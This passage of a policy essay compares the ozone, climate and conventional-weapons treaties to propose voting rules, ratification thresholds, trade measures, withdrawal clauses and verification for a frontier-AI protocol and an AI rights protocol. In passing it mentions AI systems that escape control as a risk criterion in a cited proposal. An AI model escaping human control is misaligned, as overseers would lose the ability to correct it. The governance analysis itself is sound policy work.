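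An AI convention could avoid this argument by including one sentence on how its parties adopt protocols. If drafters want to let a majority start negotiations on a protocol, they should also say whether a majority can adopt it.

### Changing limits by vote in the ozone treaties

The American argument for a non-binding document is partly that governments can revise guidelines quickly, without a new round of ratification. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can also revise a binding agreement quickly. Its parties have two procedures for changing its controls.

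Parties to the Montreal Protocol use an *adjustment* to tighten limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. A party proposes the change at least six months before a meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may vote, and the adjustment passes if two-thirds of those voting support it, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It normally binds every party six months after the official notification.

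The parties to the Montreal Protocol use an *amendment* to add a new group of chemicals. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, on climate-warming refrigerants, entered into force in January 2019. The United States had no duty under the amendment to reduce those refrigerants until it ratified it in 2022.

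The parties have used adjustments to make large changes without asking each parliament to ratify a new treaty. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule probably still helped, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain for a longer deadline or an exemption before the vote. Under the weapons convention's practice, a government can block a proposal just by objecting.

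The rule also protects parties that might lose out. Until the parties changed it in the early 1990s, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, so small consumers could not impose costs on the big ones by outnumbering them. The present double majority protects developing countries in a similar way.

### A climate convention without a voting rule

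The UNFCCC's parties have never agreed on a voting rule. The convention required its first conference of the parties, in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. Some governments wanted a majority to be able to adopt a protocol, but oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia, opposed this. Because the rules themselves needed consensus, governments that preferred consensus could keep it by blocking any other voting rule, and they did. At every conference since, the parties have applied the draft rules except Rule 42, which covers voting.

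Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 to write a voting rule into the convention itself. The parties have not adopted that either.

In practice, much depends on who presides over the conference. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference, Patricia Espinosa, declared the main decisions adopted over Bolivia's objection, arguing that consensus does not give one country a veto. In Doha two years later, the Qatari president did the same over Russian protests. Overriding an objection can keep a conference from failing, but only when the objector is isolated and the president is bold, and the objector may retaliate. At the next round of talks, in Bonn in June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's two standing committees, so that committee did no formal work during the two-week session.

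The climate treaties also have no equivalent of the ozone adjustment. Kyoto's parties agreed in Doha on new emission limits for 2013 to 2020, but they did so through an amendment, which three-quarters of the parties had to accept. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

Computing and AI methods change much faster than power stations. A limit on AI training that took eight years to enter into force would probably be useless by then.

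### Which AI limits a vote could change

The ozone model fits a frontier-risk protocol quite well in one respect, because some of the protocol's limits would be numbers. The EU's AI Act, for example, already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. A fixed figure goes out of date quickly. If developers find a way to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power, a limit that once covered dangerous systems will no longer cover them.

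A protocol could sort its provisions by how its parties may change them:

| Provision | How to change it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power above which training needs a licence | Adjustment | Better training methods make the figure obsolete |
| Test results that move a system into a stricter risk tier | Adjustment | The tests and the systems both improve |
| Lists of approved tests and security measures | Annex that parties can object to | These are technical details and need frequent updates |
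| A new category of banned systems | Amendment | It creates a new duty |
| Powers of inspectors, and sanctions | Amendment | Parliaments will expect to approve them |

The boundary between an adjustment and an amendment is less clear for AI than for chemicals, which are either on the list or not. Lowering the licensing threshold a hundredfold would formally change only a number, but it could bring universities and hundreds of small companies under a protocol that governments ratified to restrain a few large laboratories. Drafters could limit the size of a single adjustment, perhaps to a factor of ten, and require an amendment for anything larger.

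The convention would also need a rule for loosening limits. If tests improve and a class of systems turns out to be harmless, the parties should be able to relax the limit on it. But developers and their governments will press for looser limits whether or not the evidence supports them. One answer would be to require a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten it.

### Why states may refuse to be outvoted

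Governments accepted adjustments for CFCs when companies were already developing substitutes, so losing a vote would have meant higher costs for a few industries. A country that lost a vote on frontier AI might have to halt work it considered essential to its economy and defence, with no substitute available, while most of the countries voting would have no such work to halt.

A weighted vote, like the original ozone rule, would answer part of this objection. In a protocol with sixty parties, three of which have frontier developers, an adjustment might need forty votes, including two of those three. The other fifty-seven parties could not then adopt an adjustment that all three opposed, and none of the three could block one alone. If only two countries had frontier developers, say China and the United States, a majority of them would have to mean both, so each would keep its veto.

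This is still better than consensus, because Russia or any other party without frontier developers would lose its veto. A limit that binds only one of the two leading countries might be worth little to the other, so both may need to agree in any case. The drafters would need a fair way to decide which countries count as leading, and to revise that list when a new country catches up.

National constitutions could also cause trouble. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce the Montreal Protocol parties' later decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant. The judges saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make US law. The case concerned exemptions, not adjustments, but a company facing a lower limit on AI training would cite it. Clear limits on what a vote can change would help, as would national laws requiring regulators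 to apply adjustments.

Some governments will refuse any such rule. For them the protocol could include an objection procedure, which lets a state keep the old limit if it objects in time. This would often defeat the purpose of a safety limit, since the state most likely to object is the one whose laboratories the new limit would restrain. The other parties could respond by agreeing that the stricter limit takes effect only if none of the leading countries objects. This would restore the leading countries' veto over that limit, but no state would be held to a restriction its rivals had escaped.

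### Changing a rights ban

A rights protocol would need fewer changes, because social scoring does much the same harm however simple the software, and no threshold of computing power determines when it becomes unacceptable.

The practices will change, though. A government might stop scoring people and start predicting which of them will protest. The protocol's committee of experts could handle many such cases by interpreting the existing ban, much as the UN's Human Rights Committee publishes comments on how to apply the 1966 covenant to new circumstances. For a practice that the ban clearly does not cover, the parties could adopt an amendment. Some parties might not ratify it, but uneven obligations would do less harm here than in a safety agreement.

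An adjustment procedure would let two-thirds of the parties weaken the rights protocol's ban for everyone, for instance by exempting surveillance at borders. A state that joined to protect its residents' rights should not lose part of the ban because other governments find it inconvenient, so it makes sense to leave the procedure out of this protocol.

### Could opponents of one AI protocol hold up the other?

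If a shared conference of the parties decides everything by consensus, governments could obstruct protocols, most obviously by blocking one to win concessions on another. A government that opposes a ban on mass surveillance could object to the frontier-risk protocol, which it might otherwise tolerate, until the other states drop the surveillance ban. A government that doesn't want inspectors in its data centres could object to the rights protocol until the other states drop the inspections.

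An opponent can also prevent the parties from meeting formally. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the weapons convention's rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted the participation of observers, including campaign groups. As a result, the parties held their annual meeting informally. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, complains that such uses of consensus block progress on incendiary weapons as well as autonomous ones. The two subjects have little in common except that they are discussed at the same meeting.

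It happened again in 2026, when Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference, according to Løvold. The parties never adopted the agenda or rules of procedure. They agreed on the mandate for autonomous weapons but could not formally review how the convention and its existing protocols were working. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this disappointing at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties.

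Opponents can also keep a subject off the agenda. At the September meeting, Russia opposed a discussion of explosive weapons in towns and cities, arguing that the parties should take up new topics only if these already had consensus. The United Nations transcript records no agreement to this condition. If the parties to an AI convention accepted it, any government could block discussion of a protocol it disliked.

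Separate meetings would remove some of this danger. The Montreal Protocol's parties hold their own meetings, at which states outside the protocol have no vote. An AI convention could provide for the same arrangement, so that once a protocol was in force only its own parties would set its agenda, budget and limits. A government that had rejected the rights protocol could still obstruct business in the conference of the parties to the convention, but it could not stop the rights committee from reviewing reports or the frontier-risk protocol's parties from changing a threshold.

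Adopting the protocols would remain the vulnerable stage. The best protection is to put a voting rule in the convention itself, since the climate convention's parties have failed for three decades to agree on one afterwards. The two protocols could have different voting rules. A two-thirds vote would suit the rights protocol, which is useful even if its opponents stay out. For the frontier-risk protocol, the convention could require a two-thirds vote that includes the leading AI countries, because a text they reject would do little to reduce the danger. Countries that oppose surveillance rules could then delay a protocol only if they had frontier developers of their own.

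China might be such a country. It could not veto the rights protocol under this arrangement, but it could make its vote for the frontier-risk protocol depend on what happened to the rights protocol. A voting rule can't prevent that kind of bargain. The drafters could reduce the temptation by having states adopt the rights protocol first, or in a separate negotiation, so that states could no longer bargain over it when the talks on frontier risks began.

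## Joining, staying out and leaving

After states adopt a protocol, each government decides whether to ratify it. If the protocol's duties are interdependent, that decision depends on which other governments join.

### Duties that depend on other states

When some states ignore an interdependent duty, the duty may no longer achieve its purpose, or it may disadvantage the states that still comply.

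General treaty law already has special rules for these duties. Under some treaties, a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is unrelated to the ozone convention, allows any of the others to suspend its own performance in such cases. Disarmament treaties are the standard example. The article makes an exception for rules that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, which lawyers generally take to include human-rights treaties, so a government may not start torturing prisoners because another government does.

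A government's ban on its own social scoring can work even if no other state joins, while a ban on dangerous AI systems mostly depends on others joining. A ban on exporting surveillance tools is harder to classify. A rights protocol might forbid companies to sell such tools to governments that would use them for mass surveillance. This would protect people in the buyer's country only if the buyer could not get similar tools elsewhere. If three companies supplied the whole market and two were in member states, the ban would probably raise prices and cause delays. If there were twenty suppliers, mostly outside the protocol, it would change very little. A government might still refuse to let its companies take part in repression, whatever their competitors did. The drafters could make the ban on domestic surveillance binding at once and delay the export ban until most of the main exporting countries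 had joined.

A frontier ban can also remove much of the risk even if some capable states stay out. Suppose three countries are training dangerous systems, and each has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. If two countries join the ban and stop, and the third continues as before, the chance falls to 3%, a reduction of about two-thirds.

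The third country could attract the engineers and investors that the other two had lost, and take greater risks as it grew. Or it might slow down, if it had been hurrying only to keep up with them. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The disadvantage to the two countries that stopped is easier to predict, since they would give up profits and perhaps military power while the third kept both. Leading countries may therefore all be unwilling to join a partial ban first, even if it would be good for the world.

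### Counting ratifications and weighing them

A fixed number of ratifications, such as the twenty that each weapons protocol needed, works poorly for interdependent duties. Twenty states without AI developers could bring a frontier-risk protocol into force. The ozone and climate protocols also required the ratifying countries to account for a minimum share of the problem.

Article 16 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set two conditions for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989. At least eleven countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had to ratify it, and the Vienna Convention had to be in force. Both conditions were met in time, and the protocol took effect on that date.

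Article 25 of the *1997 Kyoto Protocol to UNFCCC* (1997) required 55 parties to ratify the protocol before it took effect, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. China's and India's emissions did not count towards the 55%, because only industrialised countries would have emission limits.

This kind of threshold protects countries that ratify early. Romania ratified the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, but its emission limit did not become binding until the protocol entered into force in February 2005. It therefore never had to restrain its industry while most of its competitors were free to ignore the agreement.

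### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's future

The UNFCCC (1997) published an official table of emissions for applying the 55% rule. The ratification dates below are from the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

| Country | Share of the group's 1990 emissions | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | Never |
| Russia | 17.4% | November 2004 |
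| Japan | 8.5% | June 2002 |
| Germany | 7.4% | May 2002 |
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | May 2002 |
| Canada | 3.3% | December 2002 |
| Australia | 2.1% | December 2007 |
| 27 other countries | 20.9% | Various dates |

The United States signed in 1998, but President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. The remaining countries had 63.9% of the emissions, 8.9 points more than they needed. Russia's share was nearly twice that margin, so without Russia the others could reach at most 46.5%.

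Australia also refused to ratify at the time, which reduced the margin to 6.8 points. Germany or Japan could then have blocked the protocol alone, since each had a larger share than that. But both had ratified by early June 2002 and could no longer bargain over ratification, while Russia had waited and still could.

Iceland became the 55th party on 23 May 2002, by a count of the official list. By the end of that year the ratifying countries had about 44% of the emissions, and that share barely changed for almost two years. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would speed up its work on Kyoto. Many observers thought the two were connected. Russia's target was also easy to meet, because the protocol required it only to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that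 when Soviet industry collapsed. Russia could therefore expect to have spare emission allowances to sell.

Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, raising the total to almost 62%, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later. In a declaration recorded by the United Nations Treaty Collection, Russia noted that the protocol could take effect only if Russia ratified it. It also put off deciding whether to accept any emission limits after 2012.

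Ukraine had an emission target but was missing from the official table, which covers only the 34 countries that had reported their emissions by the day states adopted the protocol. Ukraine's ratification in April 2004 therefore did not count toward the 55%. If a similar rule for AI relied on each country's own reports, a government could avoid being counted by reporting nothing.

### A threshold based on computing power

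Suppose the frontier-risk protocol needs twenty ratifications from countries that together have a certain share of the world's computing power for advanced AI. These shares for the four imaginary states and the rest of the world are invented:

- Belmora has 40%.
- Arvania has 30%.
- Cordia has 15%.
- Dunland has 1%.
- All other countries together have 14%, and none of them has more than 2%.

If the protocol requires a share of *T*%, a country with more than (100 − *T*)% can block it alone, because the rest of the world cannot reach *T*% without that country. Once Belmora has refused to join, the other countries have only 60% between them, so a smaller share is enough for a veto.

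| Required share | Countries that can block alone | Countries that can block once Belmora has refused |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Belmora, Arvania and Cordia | The protocol has already failed |
| Two-thirds | Belmora | The protocol has already failed |
| 55% | None | Arvania and Cordia |
| 40% | None | Arvania |

With a two-thirds threshold, Arvania can safely ratify early because the ban will not bind it unless Belmora joins. But Belmora can keep the ban out of force for as long as it likes, and may demand large concessions for joining. With a 40% threshold, Arvania and Cordia could bring the ban into force with the help of eighteen small countries. Belmora would lose its veto but would be free to build the systems that the other two had given up.

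With a 55% threshold, Cordia would be in much the same position as Russia in 2004. It has less than half of Belmora's computing power, and its ratification isn't essential at first. Once Belmora refuses to ratify, the protocol cannot take effect without Cordia.

No threshold for entry into force fully protects early joiners without giving large holdouts a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a strict threshold, requiring ratification by 44 named states. It is still not in force because several of them, including China and the United States, have never ratified it.

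The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America avoided this problem. It had demanding conditions for entry into force, but any state could waive them for itself. The treaty took effect in 1969 among the states that did so. Brazil ratified it in 1968 but did not waive the conditions until 1994. An AI protocol could offer the same choice. Arvania might insist on waiting for Belmora, while a country with no frontier developers could accept the ban immediately.

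The drafters could also set different thresholds for different duties. Reporting and inspector training might start after twenty ratifications, and the ban only after countries with two-thirds of the computing power had ratified. Belmora could then delay the ban but not the reporting or training.

Measuring the shares would be difficult. Kyoto's drafters could use emissions from 1990 because a country's share of emissions changes slowly. A country's share of computing power might double in two years, so the protocol would need recent figures, preferably from independent experts. The drafters would also have to decide which country's share each computer belongs to. If a company from Belmora owns a data centre in Dunland, its capacity would count towards Dunland's share by location but Belmora's by ownership. Dunland can inspect the building, but Belmora may have more influence over the company.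 The drafters might require the protocol to pass the threshold under both methods.

### Why the ozone protocol moved faster

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Convention adopted | 22 March 1985 | 9 May 1992 |
| Convention in force | 22 September 1988 | 21 March 1994 |
| Protocol adopted | 16 September 1987 | 11 December 1997 |
| Protocol in force | 1 January 1989 | 16 February 2005 |
| From adopting the convention to adopting the protocol | 2 years 6 months | 5 years 7 months |
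| From adopting the protocol to its entry into force | 1 year 3 months | 7 years 2 months |
| From adopting the convention to the protocol's entry into force | 3 years 9 months | 12 years 9 months |

Measured from adoption, the ozone protocol entered into force far more quickly than the climate protocol. The gap of about three months between the ozone convention's entry into force and its protocol's is a less fair measure, because the Vienna Convention took three and a half years to enter into force, much longer than the climate convention, and states had adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention took effect.

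British researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after states adopted the Vienna Convention. This alarming finding probably sped up negotiations on the Montreal Protocol, although scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole when governments adopted the protocol in 1987. The protocol describes its limits as precautionary.

A stronger explanation is that the ozone problem was smaller and easier to solve. The original protocol limited eight chemicals, and only a few companies made most of the supply. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. Kyoto covered six gases or groups of gases from sources including power stations, transport, metal production, cattle, rice fields and rubbish dumps, and no single industry could replace all of these sources.

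American support also made a difference. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none in March 1988. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, it voted 95 to none against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or that set limits for industrialised countries without new commitments from developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol did but gave those with low consumption an extra ten years to comply.

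States also adopted Kyoto before it was finished. They left the rules for trading emission allowances and for dealing with violations to later meetings, and did not settle most of the details until November 2001. Most governments apparently wanted to know those details before ratifying. Only two countries with emission targets, Romania and the Czech Republic, had ratified by the end of 2001, and nineteen more did so between 23 May and 4 June 2002.

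The weighted threshold explains only about a third of the time between Kyoto's adoption and its entry into force. If 55 ratifications had been enough, the protocol would have entered into force in August 2002, two and a half years earlier than it did.

Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, just as ozone-depleting chemicals had only a few leading producers, which should make negotiations simpler. But it lacks the substitutes that made the ozone limits easier to accept. If a frontier-risk protocol still had no risk tests or inspection rules, countries might also take a long time to ratify it, as they did with the Kyoto Protocol.

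### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Its parties had to stop importing the original controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. A country outside the protocol could therefore lose both its supply of the chemicals and some of its export markets.

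Some less obvious rules closed loopholes:

- A country's consumption normally means what it produces plus imports minus exports. From 1993, however, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If it made 100 tonnes and sold 20 tonnes to a non-party, all 100 tonnes counted against its own limit.
- A party that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. It cannot ignore an amendment and keep all the trading rights.
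- A non-party can escape the trade bans if it submits data and the parties agree that it complies fully with the limits.
- A country that joins late must immediately meet the limits that apply to the original parties, unless it qualifies for the extra time given to developing countries. Waiting therefore brings no easier schedule.

A frontier-risk protocol could copy the trade bans, with varying success:

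| Ozone rule | Equivalent for frontier AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No imports of controlled chemicals from non-parties | No use of prohibited AI models from non-parties | People can copy models or reach them online |
| No exports of controlled chemicals to non-parties | No sales of advanced AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties | Smuggling, and countries learning to make their own |
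| No imports of products containing the chemicals | No imports of software or robots that run on prohibited models | Sellers can hide which model they use |
| Possible ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Ban on goods that a prohibited model helped to design | Customs officers cannot tell from the goods |

In 1993 the ozone treaty's parties decided that the last measure in this table was not feasible. Chips are probably the best target for AI trade restrictions, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. But the United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, and China has responded partly by investing heavily in its own. Export bans seem more likely to delay a large, determined country than to stop it.

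The effect of trade bans also depends on which countries have joined. If most chipmaking countries were parties, Dunland would find it very hard to stay out. But if Belmora made most of the chips, a trade ban could hurt the parties more than it hurt Belmora. A weighted threshold would help here too, because the trade bans would begin only once enough important countries had joined.

Refusing surveillance tools to countries outside the rights protocol would make more sense than refusing them every AI product. The governments that stayed out would often be the ones most likely to misuse those tools, and a wider ban could deprive their hospitals and schools of useful software.

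### Paying countries to join

The original Montreal Protocol had no fund. China and India stayed out, partly because they did not want to pay for replacing chemicals that richer countries had used for decades. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The amendment that made the fund permanent took effect on 10 August 1992, according to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, but the fund had already begun work on an interim basis. The fund helps explain why nearly every country eventually joined the protocol, but not why the protocol entered into force so quickly in 1989, before the fund existed.

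The fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs they incur by complying. If a refrigerator factory must replace its equipment to use a different gas, the fund can pay for the change, but not for running the factory. Industrialised countries finance the fund according to the scale used for UN budget contributions. Developing and industrialised countries have balanced representation on its executive committee, so donors cannot control it alone.

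Article 5 of the protocol also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply with the limits depends on the promised funds and technology. If a developing country reports that it cannot comply because these have not arrived, the other parties must discuss the problem at their next meeting and cannot start non-compliance procedures against it in the meantime.

A rights protocol could use a similar fund quite easily. The fund might pay a city to replace a banned camera system with ordinary policing equipment, or pay to train the judges who would hear complaints. The costs would be fairly clear, although donors would need to avoid rewarding a government for having bought the banned system.

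Most countries have no prohibited frontier AI systems to give up, but they might still need money to inspect data centres and secure computer networks. Access to safe AI models and computing power could be a better reward than cash, particularly if access ended when a country left the protocol. A fund would do little to persuade the leading countries, though. The ozone fund moved money from rich countries to poorer ones, but an AI fund would have to compensate the United States or China for giving up what each may regard as essential to its security.

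### Leaving a protocol but staying in the convention

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002 and had to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. Its emissions rose, and on 15 December 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The protocol required one year's notice, so Canada left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended and before the compliance committee could decide whether it had met the target.

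Canada remained a party to the UNFCCC, kept reporting its emissions and attending meetings, and joined the Paris Agreement in 2016. This is good evidence that a framework convention can keep a country involved after it rejects a protocol. But Canada also escaped an obligation it was about to fail to meet, and had little to lose by doing so.

Japan and Russia remained parties to the Kyoto Protocol but accepted no emission limits for 2013 to 2020. The protocol allowed this because it required a country's written consent to any new limit. A frontier-risk protocol with the same rule might keep all its parties while the ones that mattered accepted no new restrictions.

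### How easy should it be to leave?

Existing treaties give very different answers:

| Treaty | Earliest withdrawal | Notice | Must the state cite extraordinary events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | After four years of limits | One year | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | Three years after it binds the state | One year | No |
| START nuclear arms treaty (1991) | Any time | Six months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any time | Three months | Yes |
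| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any time | One year, longer if the state is at war | Yes |

The most detailed treatment of this question for AI is Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026). The paper describes a hypothetical agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Some countries outside the agreement have a smaller but real ability to build frontier AI.

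Finke proposes an agreement that would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limit, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A single country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

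The four-month notice period is based on an estimate of how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started to build a data centre, the parties could therefore leave the agreement before that country was ready. Four months is shorter than most notice periods; Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which only about 28% had shorter ones.

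Another advantage of short notice is that the remaining parties can respond quickly. If Belmora gave notice and Arvania followed a week later, both would be free at almost the same time. With a year's notice, Arvania would have longer to persuade Belmora to stay, but Belmora would also have longer to buy chips and prepare its next training run. An AI protocol could reduce that risk by letting inspectors keep working until the notice expired and by stopping chip sales to a country as soon as it gave notice.

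Finke's fixed term creates a similar risk, as the paper acknowledges. If companies expected the agreement to end after five years, they could prepare large projects and start them as soon as it ended. They could also lobby their governments against renewal. A limit that continued until the parties voted to loosen it would be safer, though governments might hesitate to join on those terms.

### Should there be an exit clause at all?

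Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. One reason is that such clauses have caused trouble. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and many states still do not accept North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Another reason is the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. This example does not help Finke's case much, because any party could also end that treaty after a minimum term by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934.

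Omitting a withdrawal clause might not keep a determined government in the treaty. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might qualify. But the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty would surely have foreseen this one. A country that wanted to respond to such an outsider would have to break the treaty or fall behind. It seems wiser to allow withdrawal after extraordinary events, provided the departing country must give its reasons and face questions from the other parties.

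The case for omitting a withdrawal clause is much stronger for a rights protocol. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights has no such clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not. The covenant's first optional protocol does allow withdrawal. Jamaica withdrew from it the same year, after a series of complaints from prisoners sentenced to death, but remained bound by the covenant. A ban on social scoring should follow the covenant and omit the clause, because residents most need the ban's protection when their government wants to abandon it.

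### When an important party leaves

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because it no longer has enough parties to meet its original threshold for entry into force. Suppose the frontier-risk protocol entered into force with countries that had 70% of the computing power, and Belmora then left with its 40%. The ban would still bind Arvania and the other remaining parties, although together they would have only 30% of the computing power. The two-thirds threshold had protected Arvania from being bound in that situation.

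The drafters could instead allow any remaining party to suspend its duties after an emergency meeting if the parties' share fell below the threshold. Ending the ban automatically would be riskier, because Belmora could then destroy the protocol by leaving. An emergency meeting would give the other parties a chance to offer Belmora something, restrict its supply of chips or agree to keep the ban without it.

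Under Article 27 of the *1997 Kyoto Protocol to UNFCCC*, a country that leaves the climate convention also leaves the protocol. Withdrawal from a convention may not be a remote possibility, since President Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the UNFCCC. The same rule in an AI convention would create a risk, because a government that objected to the convention's human-rights duties could withdraw and also escape the ban on dangerous AI. The convention could instead keep a departing state bound by the frontier-risk protocol, with a vote at that protocol's meetings and a share of its costs, until the state gives separate notice under the protocol's own exit clause.

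## Verification written into each protocol

The duties in a frontier-risk protocol are interdependent, so its parties will want proof that their rivals are complying. A rights protocol depends much less on such proof, and if a country breaks the ban, its own residents are often the first to notice. The two protocols would therefore need different kinds of verification. Some conventions already have protocols that are verified in quite different ways.

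### Four steps

Checking a treaty involves four tasks:

1. collecting information, for example from government reports, satellites or visits;
2. reviewing it for gaps, errors and signs of a breach;
3. deciding whether a state has broken its duties;
4. responding with help, criticism or penalties.

A treaty can provide well for verification but badly for enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but only the UN Security Council can then impose sanctions, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The Biological Weapons Convention is weak even on verification because it has no inspections. The Soviet Union was a party to it but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors revealed the programme.

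### Reports on mines, but no inspectors

Some governments wanted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to include a way of monitoring compliance when it was negotiated in 1978–1980. The parties did not agree on a general mechanism until 2006, according to UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism*, and it is mild. Governments report on matters such as their laws and military training, consult one another about concerns, and can ask a pool of experts for help. A later conference told the chair of the annual meetings to encourage more governments to report, which suggests that many were not reporting.

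The amended protocol on mines had gone further ten years earlier. Under Articles 13 and 14 in the United Nations text, its parties submit reports and meet to discuss them every year, and they must punish anyone who wilfully kills or seriously injures civilians in breach of the protocol. The protocol on blinding lasers has four short articles, none of which mentions reports or meetings. Both protocols entered into force in 1998, so for eight years a state that had accepted both had to report on its mines but not its lasers.

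Even the mines protocol stops after the second step. Its technical annex requires new anti-personnel mines to give a detector a signal at least as strong as eight grammes of iron would. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A laboratory could test a sample of mines against these figures, but the protocol gives nobody the right to demand a test, and no committee decides whether a state has broken the rules. The annual conferences have at least continued, and UNODA's *Final document* (2025) comes from the one held in November of that year.

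### Montreal's data reports

Parties to the Montreal Protocol report each year how much of each controlled chemical they produced, imported and exported. The secretariat compares the figures with each country's limits and sends exporters' figures to importing countries so those countries can look for discrepancies. By July 2026, 197 parties had reported for 2024 and only Armenia had not, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). Exporters had named the destination for 99% of the exports they reported, and importers had named the source for 72% of their imports.

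The later steps follow UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998). A case can begin when another party complains, the secretariat notices a problem or a government reports itself. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then tries to establish the facts and find "an amicable solution". It makes recommendations, but the meeting of all the parties decides. The possible responses, which UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991) set out in draft, are assistance, cautions and the suspension of some rights under the protocol.

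Most cases are undramatic. Zambia reported consuming more HFC refrigerants than its limit allowed, then found that it had counted some blends twice. Its corrected figures were within the limit. Israel reported itself for exceeding its 2024 limit on HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants. It consumed 4.33 tonnes against a limit of 1.60 (both figures are weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone). It had lifted its import limits for defence and medical uses during the war, and its consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025.

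North Korea was harder to deal with. It exceeded its targets for HCFCs in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 the parties suspended trade in these chemicals with it, the first time they had used the third type of response. North Korea replied that UN sanctions had cut off the technical help it needed to comply. The suspension may not change much, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021.

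All of this depends on figures that governments supply about themselves, so a factory that no government reports would not appear in the system. The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and a secretariat official told the July 2026 meeting that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done so.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol had ended almost all CFC production by 2010. But from about 2013 the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to blow insulating foam, fell more slowly in the air than scientists expected, and in 2018 researchers concluded that emissions had risen. Unreported factories were probably making the gas.

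Air samples from South Korea and Japan linked part of a global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reported that annual emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, while annual global emissions had risen by 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global rise to the region and identified new production and use as the likely cause. Too few stations were close enough to other possible sources to determine where the rest came from.

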